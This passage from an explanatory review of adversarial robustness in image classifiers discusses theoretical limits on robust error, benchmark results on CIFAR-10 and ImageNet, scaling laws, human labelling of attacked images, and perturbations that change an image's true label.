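| 4 | 6 and 7, 0 and 7 | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 and 7, 0 and 7, 6 and 16 | 2 | 50% |

At ε = 4 there are two links, both involving the traffic light at 7. A classifier that answers "ox" for everything below 11 fails only on that image. At ε = 6 the attacker can merge 0 with 7 and 6 with 16, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier always attains the minimum error, as in this example.

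The minimum error rises above zero when ε reaches half the distance between the closest images with different labels, because that pair is then linked. We can calculate this value of ε from the ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Budget at which the minimum error exceeds zero |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27/255 |
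| SVHN | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.09 |

These figures again leave out the noisy images and conflicting duplicates. Such cases affect matching less than they affect the smallest distance, because one conflicting pair adds only one unavoidable error.

Bhagoji's team ran the calculation in ℓ2, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as 3s and 7s in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, a cat and a horse could be perturbed into the same image only if they were within a distance of 1 of each other, which is a root mean square difference of less than 5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Only near-duplicates with different labels could therefore produce an unavoidable error.

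They also trained networks adversarially for the same tasks. Training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 even though the calculated limit, the budget an attacker needs to reduce every classifier to guessing on these images, is much larger there than on MNIST.

### Why matching is too optimistic

The calculation is exact for the images in the sample, but it tends to understate the minimum error for the whole distribution. The best classifier for a sample can fit its peculiarities, so on average its error is no higher than that of the best classifier for the distribution. The difference can be large in high dimensions, as in the earlier example of two touching half-cubes whose samples look far apart.

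Collecting more images does not easily solve this. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the limit itself is unstable. An attacker has just enough reach to bring three equally common classes together at one point, so the minimum error is two-thirds. If one class is even slightly out of reach, the attacker can merge only the other two, and the minimum error drops to one-third.

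For two Gaussian classes with the same spread, the minimum error has an exact formula, so no sample is needed. The attacker's best strategy is to shift each class towards the other as far as the budget allows, and the resulting overlap is the minimum error. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, with the 3,072 values and noise level used earlier, the minimum error at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is about five in a billion. The classifier trained on one example has a robust accuracy of only 1%, and all of the difficulty comes from not knowing the pattern.

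Dohmatob extended the result to any attack that can be described as a list of permitted changes, including ones that erase pixels and have no natural distance. He also derived formulas that do not require matching. One of them guarantees an error of at least

1/2 − α((ε − D)/2),

where D is the distance between the centres of the two classes and α(t) is an upper bound on the probability that an image lies farther than t from the centre of its class. This guarantees something only if most images lie within (ε − D)/2 of their class centre. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 14 from the average image in ℓ2, and probably not much closer to the average of its own class, so the formula is empty until ε is well above 20.

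Later work covers more than two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that the minimum error over all classifiers is also a lower bound for any smaller family, such as neural networks of a given design. Even when this bound is too low to be informative, the networks people can train may still have a large unavoidable error.

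### The volume that a class fills

Shafahi's Theorem 2 needs the density bound U_c, which nobody had measured for photographs in 2018. The June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues provides a rough estimate. For each class, they found the principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which its images vary most, and drew the smallest box along those axes that contained every image. They then calculated

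λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

where n is the number of colour values in an image. A class that fills the whole cube has λ = 0.

| Dataset | Average λ at 32 × 32 | Average λ at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the vegetable seed photographs, these values correspond to boxes whose sides have a geometric mean of 0.45 at the smaller size and 0.054 at the larger. The figures support the idea that photographs satisfy Pal and colleagues' localization condition, but that condition alone does not make a robust classifier possible.

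If a class lies inside a box, its highest density is at least one divided by the volume of the box. For an average VegSeed class at 32 × 32, that is

U_c ≥ exp(0.80 × 3,072) ≈ e^2458,

or about 10^1067. With this density, the share guaranteed by Theorem 2, 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), stays below zero until πε² + ln(2πε) exceeds 2,458. That happens at ε ≈ 28, compared with the standard budget of 0.5. Two random points in the cube are typically closer together than that, so the theorem starts to apply only when the attacker can replace the image with almost anything.

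The guarantee is even weaker for larger images. Ignoring the small logarithmic term, the attacker needs a root mean square change per value of √(λ/π). For VegSeed, that is half of the full brightness range at 32 × 32 and 96% at 96 × 96. At the larger size, ε would have to be about 160, while the diagonal of the cube is 166. If λ exceeded π, the theorem would guarantee nothing for perturbations that stay inside the cube.

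These estimates rest on few photographs. VegSeed has 300 images per class and Food-30 has 500, while most ResynthDB classes have 1,100. Three hundred images span at most 299 dimensions, so a box around them has zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional image space. To give the box volume, Malekzadeh Goradel's team made at least 30,000 versions of each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that it reproduces the true class. The box's length in most directions therefore depends on how they altered the photographs, and new photographs could easily fall outside it.

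The rise in λ with image size is especially uncertain. At 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the number of altered images per class. With so few images per dimension, the shortest sides of a fitted box tend to come out too short, even when the images are independent. But some of the rise is probably real, because neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution.

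The caveat hardly affects the conclusion about Theorem 2. Even the tighter form of the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.5 unless U_c is below about 9.5, which requires λ to be below 0.0008. For that to hold, the VegSeed estimate would have to be about a thousand times too high. A box also tends to overstate the volume of a curved or hollow class inside it, and correcting for that would raise the density further.

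### Which limits bind at the usual budgets

None of the limits calculated so far comes close to the robust accuracy of trained networks on CIFAR-10. Theorem 2 gives no meaningful limit at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for any plausible density. Matching finds no unavoidable errors in the ℓ∞ sample at 8/255. Concentration limits only classifiers that already make mistakes, and it raises an ordinary error of 5% by about one percentage point. Only the estimate based on label uncertainty rules out a substantial amount of robust accuracy, and a better search could weaken it.

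The true limit could be much tighter than these figures. Matching misses any overlap between classes that is too sparse to show up in a sample, and concentration estimates don't use the labels. With only tens of thousands of images in 3,072 dimensions, even better calculations may not determine the limit. A classifier that performs well under attack is more direct evidence, because the limit must be at least as high as its robust accuracy on new images.

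## How robust the best classifiers and people are

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks now label about three-quarters of test images correctly under attack at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of networks scored with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 was a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

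Two newer papers report higher scores, both from the researchers' own tests. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network that makes random choices as it runs and had no adversarial training. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 random runs, which is a sensible precaution, but randomness can still keep an attack from finding a perturbation that works, so the result needs an independent test.

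| Year | Main change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Multi-step adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training (own test) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
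| 2026 | Randomized network (own test) | – | 76.63% |

Scores are higher at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 69.24% in 2019 to 80.53% in 2020, and later to 84.97%, with 95.54% ordinary accuracy. Wu's team reports 86.06% robust accuracy and 97.00% ordinary accuracy.

On ImageNet, researchers usually use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In June 2024, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, raised the leaderboard's record for robust accuracy from 59.56% to 59.64%. The ten most robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard have an average ordinary accuracy of 77.9%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) extends adversarial training to more data and larger networks, so 59.64% may not be the highest robust accuracy achieved.

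Bunzel also compared the accuracy of 186 robust networks on unperturbed images with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, and 8.5 on ImageNet. In two cases the robust network was about 0.4 points more accurate, but small differences in design or training could explain this.

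### What raised the scores

Extra training images made the largest difference. One 2020 method reached 57.14% on CIFAR-10 with only the original training set, and 65.87% with extra photographs and the same network design. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then reported 70.69% with generated images and no extra photographs.

Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for the same length of time on different proportions of real and generated images, and tested it with a 40-step attack. When trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it had 56.9% robust accuracy and 77.2% ordinary accuracy. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

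Increasing network size or training time alone helped less. In Wu's experiments, using a larger transformer raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2%, and training the smaller one three times as long raised it to 72.5%. Training the larger one five times as long gave the 74.97% result.

A larger network can be a poor use of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total computation as Wang's team, but trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, about a point higher. Computation matters because adversarial training uses a lot of it. An update with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

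### Scores that fell under stronger attacks, and scores that cannot fall

Robust accuracies measured by attack are upper bounds, and many have fallen under stronger attacks. *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave stronger evaluations than those in almost all of the original papers. The robust accuracy of Carmon's network fell from the reported 62.5% to 59.53%, and four defences published in 2019 and 2020 scored below 2%.

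AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. MeanSparse appeared to raise the accuracy of Bartoldson's network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse replaced one of the method's steps with a smoother one when computing gradients. It cut accuracy to 73.10%, lower than the unmodified network's score. The same happened when MeanSparse was added to another CIFAR-10 network, and on RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

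Transfer attacks revealed another overestimate of robustness. Under AutoAttack, a 2021 defence built on an existing robust network had 71.28% accuracy. When testers also tried perturbations computed on the original network, accuracy fell to 64.20%. These perturbations were within the allowed budget, but attacking the defence directly had not found them.

These corrections are much smaller than the collapses of the early defences. After years of attacks, Madry's adversarially trained network from 2018 still has 44.04% robust accuracy, down from 47% in earlier evaluations. Most of the rise from 44% to about 74% is therefore probably real.

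Stronger attacks cannot lower a certified accuracy, because it rests on proofs. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2020, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Making the proof possible reduced its ordinary accuracy to 44.73%, less than half that of the best networks. RobustBench concentrates on defences tested by attack, so the 32.24% is not a record for certified methods.

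### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson's team asked whether more data and larger networks would eventually solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common convolutional design, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets had 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, which combines ordinary and attacked performance:

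L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For perfect generated images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The first two terms approach zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant.

The formula accounts for image quality through the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. It multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28, so poorer images raise E, the floor that more data cannot lower.

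To turn loss into robust accuracy, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

With the published constants, these formulas give the following predictions for a 40-step attack, which usually leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

| Network and training data | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 74% |
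| Ten times as many of both | 78% |
| Unlimited amounts of both, FID 1.65 | 84% |
| Unlimited amounts of both, perfect images | 90% |

The first row matches the size of Bartoldson's best network and the number of images it saw in training, counting repeats. That network actually scored 73.71%, close to the formula's prediction. The second row would take a hundred times as much computation for a gain of about four points. The team estimates that, even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

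The conclusion that this recipe improves slowly is well supported, but the 90% ceiling is much less certain. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so the last six points in the table are extrapolated to better images than the study had. The linear conversion from loss to accuracy also cannot hold everywhere, since it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss. A second formula the team fitted has E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%.

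The law also describes only WideResNets trained in one way, so it does not support the paper's claim that "perfect robustness is impossible" for classifiers in general. Wu's transformer has passed the best WideResNet, though only by about a point and in the researchers' own test. No result up to September 2026 comes near 90%, so the ceiling remains untested.

### People looking at the same attacked images

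Bartoldson's team suspected that the images themselves caused some of the remaining error. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions at their own pace, then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people's accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4's accuracy was 44%. If people labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

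The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, because the perturbation had produced what looked like an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

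The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People also mislabelled some of the originals, and the reported difference implies that they would have lost roughly three or four of the 9.5 points without any attack. The estimate also depends on which network the attack targeted. Perturbations computed on a less robust network usually disturb people less, so the same three people would probably have scored higher on those.

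The test had only three participants, all from the research group, so it cannot give a precise figure for human accuracy. It is better evidence that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a person sees. Many of the test images fooled the best network but remained readable to people, so networks can still improve. Salvatore and colleagues also consider networks nowhere near as robust as human vision. Their study of 18 networks found a large mismatch with human perception even in the most robust ones.

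### Are people proof that robustness is possible?

Bartoldson and colleagues summarise the main earlier experiments showing that adversarial perturbations can affect people. In 2018, Elsayed and co-workers computed perturbations on ordinary convolutional networks and showed people the altered images very briefly. The perturbations made people less accurate, but generally not when they had enough time to answer.

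Gaziv and co-workers found a stronger effect in 2023. Perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm changed people's judgements of high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and they worked better when the attacked network had been made robust first. Extra viewing time did not always help people identify the original class. Also in 2023, Veerabadran and co-workers found that subtle changes designed to fool networks influence human perception.

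Robust networks are probably better sources of perturbations that also fool people, because their weaknesses are closer to ours. A faint pattern that means nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one within the same size limit, the attacker often has to add something that resembles the wrong class. Work by Subramanian and co-workers suggests that people and networks differ partly because people recognise objects using a narrower range of fine and coarse detail. A perturbation outside that range can therefore change a network's answer without affecting a person's.

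Experiments may overstate how robust people are. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement with respect to the pixels, so every experiment on people uses perturbations designed for something else. These may have only a fraction of the effect of a direct attack of the same size, as with perturbations transferred between networks.

Perturbations made to fool one network often fool others, but those made using ordinary networks rarely fool people who have time to look. People therefore seem to lack the weaknesses that those networks share, though they could still have weaknesses of their own, like the ones Nakkiran found in individual networks.

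Experiments on animals come somewhat closer to a direct attack. Guo and co-workers (2022) found that neurons in the visual system of primates are susceptible to adversarial perturbations, and concluded that the internal representations of adversarially trained networks are already as robust as biological ones. The finding weakens the assumption that biological vision is robust at every stage, but it does not show that a small perturbation would change what an animal recognises, because later stages of processing may correct the error.

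People are good evidence that a classifier can be accurate without being fooled by the perturbations found so far. Their robust accuracy in the strict sense cannot be measured, because no one can search for the perturbation that would affect them most.

### When a small perturbation changes the true label

All the robust accuracies above assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. In 2020, Tramèr and co-workers studied cases where a small perturbation does change the correct label but the network's answer stays the same. The network is then wrong because it is too insensitive to the change.

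A handwritten 1, drawn as a plain white stroke on black, looks like a 7 if a white bar eight pixels wide and two high is added at the top. The bar changes sixteen pixel values by 1 each, so the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √16 = 4, which is less than the budget of 5 used in the 2017 transfer experiments on MNIST. A network that labels every image within that budget a 1 would count as robust on the original digit, but it would misclassify the altered one.

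Under the corrupted-instance definition given at the start, answering "7" is an adversarial failure because the digit began as a 1, but under the error-region definition, answering "1" is the mistake because the image now shows a 7. No classifier can satisfy both definitions at that point, and more adversarial training at the same perturbation budget only pushes the network towards answering "1".

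Bartoldson's invalid images suggest that this already happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The team also found it during training, when the ten-step attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the training label was still "horse". Adversarial training penalises the network for classifying such images as people would.

A perfect benchmark score could still be possible even if some attacked images are invalid. Errors are unavoidable only when the attacker can make images from two classes identical, and the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are too far apart for that at 8/255. Suppose an attacked horse looks like a dog to people, but no real photograph of a dog can be turned into exactly the same image within the budget. A classifier could then use some remaining trace of the original to answer "horse". The benchmark would count that as correct, so the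 classifier would score higher than people, who would answer "dog".

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but which images are removed depends on the network under attack, because attacks on different networks produce different perturbations. Reducing the perturbation budget avoids that dependence but ignores larger changes that people still cannot see. The underlying difficulty is that a norm treats every direction alike. A bar that turns a 1 into a 7 can have the same ℓ2 norm as a faint pattern scattered over the background, although only the bar should change the label.
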